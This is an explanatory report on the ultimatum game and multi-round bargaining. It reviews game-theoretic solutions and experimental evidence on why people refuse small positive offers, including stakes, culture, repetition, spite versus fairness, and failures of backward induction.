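# Spiteful rejection in bargaining: why people and AI agents refuse small positive offers

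## The ultimatum game, its rational solution and the meaning of spite

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a fixed sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares. If the responder refuses, both receive nothing. There are no counteroffers or further rounds. Economists and psychologists have run experiments with the game since 1982 to find out whether people care about anything besides their own payoff when they bargain. It seems that they do, because people often refuse small offers even though accepting would leave them with more money. Some researchers attribute these refusals to a sense of fairness and others to spite. Since 2022, researchers have also given language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) the role of responder to see whether they refuse as people do.

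The ultimatum game suits the study of refusal because only a refusal can waste money. In the notation of Güth and Kocher (2013), *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, the proposer keeps *x* and offers *y*, which add up to the whole sum *p*. The responder's answer δ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the players receive δ*x* and δ*y*. Together they get *p* if the responder accepts, whatever the split, and nothing if the responder refuses.

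### Solving the game backwards

In this example, the proposer has $10 to divide and can offer only whole dollars, so there are eleven possible offers, from $0 to $10. We assume that both players are self-interested in the sense of *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), meaning that neither cares about the other's outcome, and that each knows this about the other.

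Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out the best choice at the last decision, then move to the earlier decision, treating the later choice as known. Here the responder decides last. She gets the amount offered if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so she accepts any offer from $1 to $10. At $0 she gets nothing either way, so she is indifferent.

The proposer can foresee how the responder will reply. If she would reject $0, his best offer is $1, and he keeps $9. If she would accept $0, he offers nothing and keeps all $10. The online course chapter *Sequential games* finds the same two solutions for this game and adds that the $1 solution depends on the money being divisible only into fixed units. If the players could divide the sum as finely as they liked, there would be no smallest positive offer for the proposer to settle on, and the only solution would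 be an offer of zero, which the responder accepts.

In the rational baseline, the responder takes any positive amount, and the proposer keeps everything or nearly everything. The prediction about the responder assumes only that she cares about nothing but her own money. The prediction about the proposer also assumes that he is sure of this. Suppose they are dividing $10, and he thinks there is a probability *q* that she will refuse anything under $4, and that otherwise she will take any positive amount. An offer of $1 then brings him $9 with probability 1 − *q*, while an offer of $4 brings him a certain $6. The larger offer earns him more on average if *q* exceeds one third. A selfish proposer may therefore offer $4, so a generous-looking offer is weak evidence of generosity. Uncertainty about the other player can't explain a refusal in the same way, because the responder moves last and already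 knows the offer.

### Threats that a proposer should not believe

The responder could announce that she will refuse any offer under $4. If the proposer believes her, he will offer exactly $4, because a lower offer would get him nothing and a higher one would leave him with less than $6. Her best reply to that offer is to accept it. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

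The same argument works for amounts other than $4. A responder who insisted on $7, or on the full $10, would also support an equilibrium. Güth and Kocher note that every possible division of the sum is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, so the Nash concept alone doesn't predict who gets what.

Backward induction gives a narrower answer because it also requires the players' choices to be rational after offers that are never made. A subgame is a part of a game that begins at a single decision and contains everything that can follow from it. In the ultimatum game, each possible offer begins a subgame in which only the responder has a choice. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The strategy "refuse anything under $4" fails this test in the subgame that follows an offer of $3, because the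 responder would get $0 by refusing and $3 by accepting. A self-interested responder would accept, so the threat to refuse is not credible, and a proposer who understands her position will ignore it.

Andreoni's lecture notes, *Ultimatum Bargaining*, explain that subgame perfection requires each choice to be a best reply when the player makes it, whatever else might have happened. A threat to refuse helps the responder only if it changes the offer, and it can't change an offer that has already been made. This reasoning doesn't depend on the number of possible offers. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game*, reduce the game to two possible offers and find a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the responder accepts either one. They also find an equilibrium that isn't subgame-perfect, in which her threat to refuse the lower offer gets her the higher one.

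Güth and Kocher show that eliminating weakly dominated strategies leads to the same result as subgame perfection. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never earns less, whatever the offer, and sometimes earns more. For example, "refuse anything under $4" is weakly dominated by "accept any positive offer", because it earns the responder the same amount if the offer is $4 or more, but less if the offer is $1, $2 or $3.

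In a Nash equilibrium, a responder can threaten to refuse a positive offer, but she never actually refuses one. In the $4 equilibrium, for example, the proposer offers $4 and the responder accepts. A responder who turns down $3 is not making a best reply to the offer she received. So when people refuse positive offers in practice, their behaviour conflicts with the Nash concept itself and not just with its stricter version. For this reason, Güth and Kocher regard the frequent refusal of low offers as more troublesome for game theory than the frequent offer of an even split. The conflict disappears only if players want something besides their own money, and from 1993 onwards economists proposed formal utility functions that include such motives.

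### Two ways to observe a refusal

In the direct-response method, the responder sees the actual offer and then accepts or rejects it. In the strategy method, she commits herself before she sees the offer, either by answering yes or no to every possible offer or by naming the smallest share she would take, called her minimum acceptable offer. The strategy method is a simplified version of a procedure that the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967.

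Asking responders in advance yields more answers to very low offers, which matter most but which proposers seldom make. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes another two-player game, in which only five of 66 first movers let the second player decide. Direct response would have produced five observations, whereas the strategy method produced 66. However, recording only a minimum acceptable offer assumes that a person who accepts $4 would accept any larger offer. Most people do behave this way, but Güth and Kocher report that a few responders refuse offers of more than half the sum, a pattern that a single minimum cannot represent.

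In standard theory, people should make the same choices whether they decide in advance or respond to an actual offer. Brandts and Charness found that they mostly did. Of 29 comparisons across many kinds of game, sixteen showed no difference, four showed one, and nine gave mixed evidence. But when the second player could punish the first, people punished much less if they decided in advance. One of the mixed cases is a 2004 ultimatum experiment by Oxoby and McLeish. Slightly more than 10% of responders who faced an actual offer of 3 out of 10 accepted it, compared with about half of those who answered in advance. For an offer of 2, the figures were 0% and 39%. These gaps are large, but Brandts and Charness did not have the data to test them statistically.

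Later evidence points the other way. In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger (2023) gave online workers a bonus of 50 cents to split and did not tell proposers which method the responders would face. Acceptances were about 20 percentage points higher among responders who saw an actual offer than under the strategy method. In a laboratory experiment with 418 people and €1 to split, the gap was 18 points after an adjustment for the size of the offer. The laboratory figure is less certain because it compares one real answer per responder with answers to every hypothetical offer. Chen and Schonger note that an analysis of only the offers actually made would show more acceptance under the strategy method, but they consider that result misleading because proposers offered slightly less to responders who would see the offer. The online experiment avoids this problem,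 though it had only 78 responders.

Chen and Schonger argue that asking responders for a minimum is equivalent to showing them an actual offer only if money is all the players care about. Otherwise the answer to one possible offer can affect how the responder feels about another. For example, a responder can take a stand by writing down a high minimum, and she loses no money if the offer turns out to be generous. It remains unclear which method usually produces more rejections. A gap of ten or twenty points between a study that used actual offers and one that asked for minimums may come from the method alone.

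### Costly refusal and the motives behind it

Both methods record what a responder does but not why. This report therefore uses a neutral term, "costly refusal", for refusing an offer worth more than what refusing will bring the responder in the same negotiation. A bargainer who turns down $2 because a counteroffer will get her $4 has not made a costly refusal. In the ultimatum game, refusing brings nothing, so every refusal of a positive offer is a costly refusal.

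A responder who turns down $2 of $10 may be spiteful, meaning that she values the proposer's loss of $8 for its own sake, enough to give up $2 for it. She may instead be averse to inequity, disliking the gap between $2 and $8 and closing it by leaving both players with nothing. Or she may be acting from negative reciprocity, giving up money to harm someone who treated her unkindly. In that case, she might well accept the same $2 if a lottery, rather than a person, had set the split.

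The responder could also turn down the $2 to build a reputation for refusing low offers, which may bring her better ones later. Aleksanyan and colleagues develop a version of this idea in which refusing is a rational long-run punishment, but only when the responder regrets losing the offer less than the proposer regrets not having offered more. In a single game between strangers who will never meet again, there is no later offer to improve, so this explanation works only if people carry habits from ordinary life into the laboratory.

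Finally, she may have refused by mistake. Güth and Kocher concede that mistakes would produce roughly the observed pattern if people make them more often when they are less costly, since refusing $1 by accident costs less than refusing $4. But they think error cannot account for how often people refuse offers that are substantial but still unfair.

Many writers blur these distinctions by calling an act "spiteful" without considering its motive. Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, collected definitions from several fields. Evolutionary biologists call behaviour spiteful if it has negative consequences for both the actor and the recipient. Behavioural economists define spite as a willingness to lower someone else's payoff at a cost to oneself, and legal theorists define it similarly for litigants. Forber and Smead (2014),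 in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, use the word for behaviour that inflicts harm without direct benefit to the actor. Under all these definitions, refusing $2 of $10 in a single game is spiteful whatever the responder had in mind. Marcus and colleagues observe that psychologists who studied the same refusals did not interpret them as spite.

One definition in their collection, given by the game theorist Henry Hamburger in 1979, does identify a distinct preference. He described spiteful acts as ones that maximize the difference between the players' payoffs even at a personal cost, so a spiteful person would rather have $4 while the other gets $1 than have $5 each. Neither a dislike of inequality nor a grudge against unkind treatment explains that choice, since the alternative is equal and nobody has been unkind. From here on, "spite" means the motive of valuing another's loss for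 its own sake, and "costly refusal" means the act of rejecting a positive offer.

### What a refusal costs

Refusing an offer has a private cost and a joint cost. The private cost is the offer minus whatever the player gets by refusing. The joint cost is the lost surplus, the total that both players would have gained by agreeing. When a responder refuses $2 of $10, the private cost is $2 and the joint cost is $10.

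A 1996 experiment by Pillutla and Murnighan, described by Marcus and colleagues, shows why the subtraction matters. Some participants could accept $2 out of $20 or refuse and still receive $1. More than a third refused when they knew the size of the sum and believed that the proposer knew about their $1. Each of them gave up $1 to deny the proposer $18, so the pair lost $19 in total. Marcus and colleagues call these people spiteful, but the choice alone doesn't establish that. Refusals were most common when participants thought the proposer knew about their $1, which fits resentment at the proposer's conduct at least as well as a desire to see the proposer lose money.

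In the $10 game the joint cost is the same for every refusal, while the private cost rises with the offer:

| Offer refused | Refuser gives up | Proposer loses | Surplus lost | Refuser's cost per dollar the proposer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $9 | $10 | $0.11 |
| $2 | $2 | $8 | $10 | $0.25 |
| $3 | $3 | $7 | $10 | $0.43 |
| $4 | $4 | $6 | $10 | $0.67 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $10 | $1.00 |

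A responder gives up less money to harm the proposer when the offer is lower. A spiteful responder would therefore refuse $1 more readily than $4, but so would a responder who dislikes inequality or wants to retaliate for an unkind act. Because all three motives predict more refusals of low offers, experimenters have to change the game to tell them apart.

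## From 1982: people refuse low offers

In 1982 Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment. They had 21 proposers, all new to the game, each divide 4 or 10 German marks with a responder. Under backward induction, the proposers would keep nearly everything and the responders would accept. The most common offer was an even split, made by seven of the 21 proposers, and the mean offer was 37%, as Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture slides.

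Responders refused few offers at first, perhaps because they had little to object to. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) mention one responder who turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later the experimenters ran the game again with experienced players. The mean offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. In 1985 Binmore, Shaked and Sutton acknowledged that these results seemed to leave game theory unable to predict how people bargain. They disputed that conclusion with an experiment in which a refusal could lead to a counteroffer.

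The experiment had only twenty-one pairs of players, all in one country and playing for small sums, so it could not show whether people in general refuse low offers. The players might have been following a local custom, thought the sums too small to care about, or needed more practice to see what was in their interest. Later experimenters tested each of these possibilities.

### Refusals in different countries

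Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Differences between the cities could have come from the translation, the currency or the experimenter, so they also ran a market game in each city. In that game, several players submit sealed bids for an object worth the same to all of them, and the highest bidder earns the difference between its value and the bid. Self-interested bidders should compete until almost nothing is left for the winner, and the bidders in all four cities soon did.

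Offers in the ultimatum game were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. Because behaviour in the market had been so similar, Roth and colleagues concluded that differences in language, currency and experimenter could not explain the variation in offers. Bargaining did not move towards the subgame-perfect equilibrium in any of the four cities as players gained experience.

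It is less clear whether the differences were cultural. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that such studies usually sample one city per country, so nobody knows whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. The findings also conflict. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, whereas Buchan and others found the reverse in 1999.

Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Refusal rates varied much more from study to study than offers did. The researchers found regional differences among responders but not among proposers. With one exception, the cultural traits they tested from standard classifications of national cultures did not account for these differences. Responders were less willing to accept offers under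 the strategy method, which agrees with Chen and Schonger's later experiments.

Nearly two thirds of the pooled results came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students, so the average describes a rather narrow range of people. Henrich (2000) ran the game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where 21 proposers offered 26% on average. In industrial societies, he notes, the mean is usually between 40% and 50%. He and a large group of colleagues then studied fifteen small-scale societies and again found wide variation. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, one of their main results was that people with more exposure to markets made higher offers, which does not fit easily with the idea that commerce makes people self-interested bargainers.

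Low offers may simply be sensible in a place where responders seldom refuse. But according to Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, no society studied so far has produced the near-zero offers of the rational baseline. Culture seems to affect how much people offer and how readily they refuse, without fully explaining why they depart from that baseline.

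### Refusals when more money is at stake

Turning down an offer of 20% costs the responder $2 when the sum is $10 and $2,000 when it is $10,000. She should therefore refuse less often as the sum rises, unless her satisfaction from punishing the proposer grows as fast as the money, in which case the sum should make no difference.

Early experiments found little difference in how people responded to low offers when the sum was larger. In Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996), responders refused three of 24 offers when the sum was $10 and five of 27 when it was $100. Straub and Murnighan (1995) asked people for the smallest offer they would accept. The mean stayed at about 20% of the sum for sums from $10 to $100, and fell below that only for imaginary sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000.

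These experiments could easily have missed an effect. Most proposers offer something near half, which almost everyone accepts at any stake, so a small study contains few offers that a responder might refuse at a $10 stake but accept at a $100 stake. To collect more of these offers, Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, had people play ten times, each time against a different anonymous opponent. They ran the experiment in the Slovak Republic, where the average monthly wage was 5,500 crowns, and set the sum at 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of pay. The three stakes had 24, 33 and 25 responders, respectively.

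In the first round they too found no reliable difference. Responders refused three of 14 offers under half at the lowest stake, one of 20 at the middle stake and four of 15 at the highest. Over all ten rounds a pattern appeared:

| Share offered | Refused at 60 crowns | Refused at 300 crowns | Refused at 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more | 1 of 84 | 2 of 93 | 1 of 95 |
| 45–49.5% | 5 of 52 (10%) | 4 of 75 (5%) | 0 of 15 |
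| 40–44.5% | 14 of 59 (24%) | 9 of 72 (13%) | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| Under 40% | 21 of 45 (47%) | 25 of 90 (28%) | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| All offers | 41 of 240 (17%) | 40 of 330 (12%) | 22 of 250 (9%) |

The refusal rate falls most clearly for offers of 40–44.5%, where the rate at the highest stake is about a fifth of the rate at the lowest. For offers under 40%, the rate doesn't fall between 300 and 1,500 crowns, partly because proposers at 1,500 crowns made more extreme offers. Twenty of their offers were under 25%, and responders refused 12 of them. Refusing an offer of 20% at that stake meant giving up about twelve and a half hours of pay.

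*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999) reports a similar result from Indonesia, where the largest sum was three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage as the stakes rose, but behaviour did not uniformly move toward the selfish prediction. Refusals became rarer in both countries but did not disappear.

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence that refusals can almost disappear when the stakes are high. The researchers ran the game in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India, with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. A day's wage was about 100 rupees, so the largest sum was worth about 200 days of work. The design encouraged low offers, with a median of 20%, so responders had many chances to refuse. At 20,000 rupees, one of 24 responders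 refused. At 2,000 rupees, or about twenty days' wages, more than a quarter refused, according to a blog summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015).

Andersen and colleagues describe refusal rates as approaching zero. This fits their data, in which one of 24 responders refused, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about one in five. The finding also comes from a single experiment, since few researchers can afford to offer people most of a year's pay.

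Responders who refuse low offers at low stakes aren't necessarily confused or careless, even if refusals do vanish at very high stakes. A person may refuse $2 out of $10 and accept $2,000 out of $10,000 because she wants to punish a stingy proposer but won't pay $2,000 to do it. People likewise buy less of most things as the price rises. The stakes experiments measure how much people will pay to refuse an offer, without showing why they refuse.

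Proposers offer nearly the same share of the money when the stakes are higher. Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers at lower and higher stakes, all with real money. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, and it was not reliably larger in studies with a wider range of stakes. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, raising the sum from the smallest (0.0034% of a country's annual income per head) to the largest (17.6%) lowered the offered share by less than six percentage points.

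As the stakes rise, responders become more willing to accept low offers, but proposers keep offering about the same share. Proposers may be acting out of caution. A proposer who could lose half a year's pay has good reason not to test how low he can go, even if he suspects the responder would accept less.

### What players learn from repetition

Practice doesn't seem to teach people to accept any offer they get. Between the first and second week of the 1982 experiment, proposers demanded more for themselves and responders refused more of their offers. In the Slovak experiment, Slonim and Roth found that refusals were spread fairly evenly over the ten rounds for most sizes of offer. But very low offers were so rare that they could have missed a modest change in how often responders refused them.

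The proposers, not the responders, changed over the ten rounds, slowly lowering their offers at 300 and 1,500 crowns. Slonim and Roth attribute this to trial and error. Each player saw only the results of his own games. When a proposer tried a lower offer at a high stake, it was usually accepted, so he was likely to try it again. At 60 crowns, lower offers were refused more often, and proposers learned to go back to a more equal split. Small initial differences in how often responders refuse can therefore grow into larger differences in what proposers offer. Slonim and Roth think this is also why behavior in the four cities in the 1991 study was most similar at the start and became more different with experience.

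On this account, a proposer learns how low an offer the responders around him will accept. His offers would approach the rational baseline only if those responders stopped refusing low ones.

### How much of an offer is fear of refusal

Experimenters use the dictator game to find out what proposers would give if nobody could refuse. One player divides a sum and the other has to take what he gets. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing, since he doesn't have to worry about being refused.

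Larney and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel, in which dictators gave away 28.3% on average and 36% of them gave nothing. Their average gift is about 12 percentage points below the average ultimatum offer of 40.4%. If that gap reflects fear of refusal, such fear accounts for roughly 30% of the typical ultimatum offer, and people would have given the rest anyway. This estimate is crude because the two averages come from different people playing for different sums. Some dictators may also give because they want approval, so 28.3% isn't a pure measure of generosity.

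Dictators differ widely in how much they give. If 36% give nothing and the overall mean is 28.3%, the others must give about 44% on average. If these givers offered the same 44% in an ultimatum game, the people who give nothing as dictators would have to offer about 34% for the overall average to reach 40.4%. This estimate rests on a simplifying assumption, but it suggests that fear of refusal mainly affects a selfish minority and raises their offers substantially.

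The effect of stakes loosely fits this picture. Larney and colleagues found that dictators give a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger, by about 0.14 standard deviations, while ultimatum offers don't change. Perhaps the risk of refusal keeps proposers from offering less. However, the difference between the two games was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence.

### The offer that earns the proposer most

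Whether a selfish proposer would do well to offer about a third depends on how often responders refuse. If he offers *y* out of a total *p*, and responders refuse that offer with probability *r*, he earns (1 − *r*)(*p* − *y*) on average. For example, if nobody refuses an even split, offering 20% earns him more than offering half only if responders refuse the lower offer less than 37.5% of the time.

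The following table uses Slonim and Roth's results at 1,500 crowns to estimate the proposer's average earnings from each range of offers. It treats each offer as the midpoint of its range, so an offer of 40–44.5% counts as 42.25% and leaves the proposer 866 crowns if the responder accepts. Responders refused 4 of 81 such offers, which reduces the proposer's average earnings to 866 × 77/81, or 823 crowns.

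| Share offered | Refusals | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 of 77 | 750 | 740 |
| 45–49.5% | 0 of 15 | 791 | 791 |
| 40–44.5% | 4 of 81 | 866 | 823 |
| 35–39.5% | 0 of 13 | 941 | 941 |
| 30–34.5% | 2 of 18 | 1,016 | 903 |
| 25–29.5% | 3 of 8 | 1,091 | 682 |
| Under 25% | 12 of 20 | up to 1,500 | at most 600 |

In the table, offers of 35–39.5% earned the proposer the most, 941 crowns. None of the 13 offers in this range was refused, but 13 are too few to show that it beats the next range down. If the true refusal rate were 10%, it would earn 847 crowns and come second. Offers between 30% and 40% earned over a fifth more than an even split, while offers under 25% earned less than an even split. The 34% offer that the dictator comparison implies for selfish proposers is in the 30–40% range. These proposers may have had a good sense of what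 responders would accept, or the match may be a coincidence.

When the sum was 60 crowns, a proposer who cared only about money and knew the refusal rates should have offered half. An even split earns the proposer about 29.6 crowns on average, if responders refuse it as rarely as they refused all offers of half or more. An offer of 45–49.5% earns 28.6 crowns, and one of 40–44.5% earns 26.4. Responders refused nearly half of all offers under 40%, and at that rate an offer of 30% would earn only 22.4 crowns. When the sum was 1,500 crowns, the same proposer should have offered little more than a third.

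In Meghalaya, the proposer could have offered even less. Villagers playing for 20,000 rupees refused one offer in 24. If they refused offers of 20% no more often than that, he would have kept about 77% of the sum on average by offering 20%.

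## 1985 to 2002: refusals in bargaining over several rounds

In the one-shot ultimatum game, a refusal ends the bargaining. Outside the laboratory, most people can refuse an offer and propose another, so economists also studied games with alternating offers. One player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer, which the first player can accept or refuse. Delay costs the players money, usually because the sum shrinks from one round to the next. If the last round ends without a deal, both get nothing.

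Extra rounds give the responder a selfish reason to refuse, since she may expect to get more by waiting. They also let her make a counteroffer, which the one-shot game does not. The counteroffer shows experimenters what she hoped to get instead, and sometimes she asks for less than she turned down.

### A game worth 100, then 25

Suppose two players have 100 points to divide in the first round and only 25 in the second. He makes the first offer, and if she rejects it, she makes the second. The second round is an ultimatum game over 25 points with the roles reversed. A self-interested player in his position would accept any positive amount, so she can keep about 25. She should therefore accept any first-round offer of 25 or more. He foresees this, offers her 25 and keeps 75.

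A self-interested responder could reasonably refuse 20 points in this game, because she expects almost 25 from the next round. If she refuses 30, however, she is bound to end up with less, since at most 25 points remain. Suppose she then proposes an even split and the first proposer accepts, so each gets 12.5. By refusing 30, she has lost 17.5 points. He has lost 57.5 of the 70 he would have kept, which brings their combined loss to 75. If he refuses her counteroffer, they lose the other 25 as well.

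Her proposal to take 12.5 after turning down 30 is a disadvantageous counteroffer, meaning one that would give its maker less than the offer just refused. It is good evidence that she refused at a loss to herself, because she would end up worse off even if the other player accepted her proposal. She also gives up fairly little to hurt him, losing about 0.30 points for each point he loses, compared with 0.43 if she refused 30 out of 100 in a one-shot game.

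### Bargaining without a last round

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the game for players who can keep making offers forever. This version has no last round from which to begin backward induction. Rubinstein's solution depends on the players' patience. Let δ₁ be the fraction of a payment's value that remains for the first player if the payment comes one round later, and let δ₂ be the same fraction for the second player. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

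Suppose the first player keeps a share *x* whenever it is his turn to propose, and the second keeps a share *y* whenever it is hers. Each has to offer the other only as much as the other could get by refusing and proposing next. The second player would get *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* to her now, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Putting the two equations together gives the first proposer's share:

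*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Crawford (2013) explains in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that if both players have the same discount factor δ, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ). The second player gets the rest. At δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets about 53%, and this share approaches half as δ approaches 1. Unequal patience matters more than moving first. With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, the first proposer keeps 71%, but if the players swap discount factors, the first proposer keeps only 36%.

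The two equations give one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rubinstein also proved that it is the only one, which is harder to show. Crawford calls this uniqueness result fragile. In this equilibrium, the second player accepts the first offer. The proposer knows how patient she is, so he can work out what waiting is worth to her and offers her that. The same is true of games with a fixed number of rounds. Players who care only about money and know everything relevant about each other should agree at once, so even a modest number of refusals is a problem for the theory.

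### The dispute over what the experiments showed

In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) responded to the 1982 ultimatum experiment with a two-round game like the one above. Their players did not simply split the money equally, so people seemed able to think strategically after all when the game gave them a reason to.

Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel reproduced that result in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*. When they varied the number of rounds and the sums, the theory did much worse in games of more than two rounds. The most common opening offer in their experiments, which they published in 1988, equaled the whole sum available in the second round.

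In a two-round game, that offer is also the equilibrium. If the sums are 100 and 25, a proposer who looks only one round ahead and a proposer who reasons back from the end will both offer 25. In a three-round game, their offers can differ. Suppose the sums are 100, 40 and 16. The first player can keep 16 in the last round, so the second player has to offer him 16 of the 40 in the second round and can keep 24 for herself. The equilibrium opening offer is therefore 24, but a proposer who looks only one round ahead offers 40. The theory may have succeeded in two-round games only because looking one round ahead happens to give the equilibrium offer there.

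Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, varied both the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Their players bargained over 100 points in every round, but the points lost value after each refusal, sometimes at different rates for the two players. The equilibrium predicted the players' behaviour poorly. First movers had an advantage, but it did not depend on the equilibrium. Ochs and Roth concluded from the pattern of refusals and counteroffers that the players were not bargaining for money alone, and they found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from earlier experiments.

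Three of their games have been the subject of a careful replication with students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Supplementary information for Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, kept close to the original instructions and had 50 people play each game ten times, with a new random match each time. In every game the points lost 40% of their value to the first player after a refusal. They lost 60% of their value to the second player in two of the games and 40% in the other. The equilibrium offers in this table follow from those rates:

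| Game | Equilibrium opening offer | Average offer in 1989, tenth game | Average offer in the replication | Opening offers refused | Refusals followed by a disadvantageous counteroffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, second player loses 60% | 16 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 32 of 250 (13%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Two rounds, second player loses 60% | 40 | 47.8 | 42.3 | 30 of 250 (12%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
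| Two rounds, second player loses 40% | 60 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 57 of 250 (23%) | 28 of 57 (49%) |

The equilibrium offers span 44 points. Ochs and Roth's average offers in the tenth game were in the predicted order but spanned only six points, and the replication's spanned about three. Proposers offered a little less than half whether the responder's position was weak or strong.

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the rules, not from differences in how willing people were to refuse at a loss. Responders who refused in the three-round game asked on average to keep 63 of the 100 points. Delay had reduced the value of those 63 points to 25, so anyone who had refused more than 25 and made the average counteroffer was asking for less than they had refused. In the two-round game where delay reduced the points' value less, the average counteroffer would have left the refuser with 67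 points worth 40, so many people could refuse an offer in the thirties and sensibly hope to do better.

Disadvantageous counteroffers, in which someone turned down money and then asked for less, were about equally common in the three games, following 12%, 9% and 11% of opening offers. The game in which delay cost less had more refusals, but almost all of the extra ones came from people who were trying to gain by refusing.

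Heggedal and McKay also ran versions in which a refusal delayed the payment but didn't shrink it. The first player had to wait a week for the money, and the second a week or a month. People refused 28% to 36% of opening offers in these games, about 18 percentage points more than when the sum shrank. But when Heggedal and McKay used each player's own measured patience to value the delayed money, only 15% to 22% of the refusals led to disadvantageous counteroffers. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people refuse at a loss, because when people lose little by waiting, most of those who refuse seem to be haggling.

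Players who refused an offer in the shrinking games also risked having their counteroffers refused. In the two-round game where the amount shrank less, this happened in 26 of 57 cases and left both players with nothing. In the three-round game, 11 of the 13 pairs that reached the last round failed to agree.

In *A comparative model of bargaining*, Bolton (1991) explained such refusals by assuming that bargainers care about both how much money they get and how it compares with the other player's. A responder like this may sensibly refuse 30 out of 100 to get half of 25 in a later round. Her payoff falls from 30 to 12.5, but she is no longer 40 points behind the other player.

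The replication fits this idea only in part. In the game where the points kept the same value for both players, an even split of the points would have been an even split of the money. Refusers asked for 67 points on average and offered 33, so they wanted more than an even split, at least as an opening position. Some may have been getting back at the proposer, while others may have noticed that the last person to propose is in a strong position. The average can't separate these motives, and people who refuse first offers may not be typical responders.

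### Whether people simply fail to look ahead

Backward induction doesn't come naturally to people, and much of this behaviour may arise because they never think about the later rounds. If so, their offers near half might be guesses at a reasonable split rather than deliberate fairness, and some refusals might be oversights.

The psychologist Eric Johnson and the economist Colin Camerer worked with two colleagues on a game to test this. Camerer and Johnson (1993) describe it in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. Two players have $5.00 to divide in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. The player who makes the first offer also makes the last one, and could keep the $1.25 in the third round. The other player would therefore have to offer him $1.25 in the second round, leaving $1.25 for herself. The equilibrium opening offer is therefore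 $1.25, and the proposer keeps $3.75.

An equal split in this game is $2.50, which is also the sum available in the second round. An offer of around $2 could therefore come from a sense of fairness or from looking one round ahead. To distinguish these explanations, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used a computer display that tracked which amounts each player examined, in what order and for how long. Solving the game backwards requires starting with the third-round sum. Players did not look at the amounts in the right order or for long enough to do this unless the researchers had taught them how.

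The average offer to another person was $2.11. People then bargained with computer players that everyone knew would follow the subgame-perfect equilibrium. A proposer had no reason to be kind to a computer or to fear that it would refuse out of resentment, yet the average offer fell only to $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, people offered the computers an average of $1.22.

Offers to people were $0.86 above the equilibrium. Replacing the human opponents with robots removed $0.27 of that gap, a little under a third, and training removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues concluded that most of the departure from equilibrium came from limited computation and some of it from fairness. They also argued that theories based on a dislike of inequality or on reciprocity can't explain the results by themselves, because these theories predict that even untrained players will make equilibrium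 offers to robots.

The split between error and fairness is less certain than these figures suggest, because it depends on the order of the steps. When Johnson and colleagues had trained players bargain with untrained people, offers settled at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium of $1.25 and $2.11. This was $0.46 more than trained players offered to robots, so the opponent seems to matter more once people understand the game. A trained proposer facing an untrained responder may want to be fair, but he also has good reason to fear that she will refuse $1.25.

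Larger prizes don't reliably lead people to use backward induction. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than forty years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Its contestants play a sequential game in which backward induction gives the best strategy, but they don't divide a sum among themselves.

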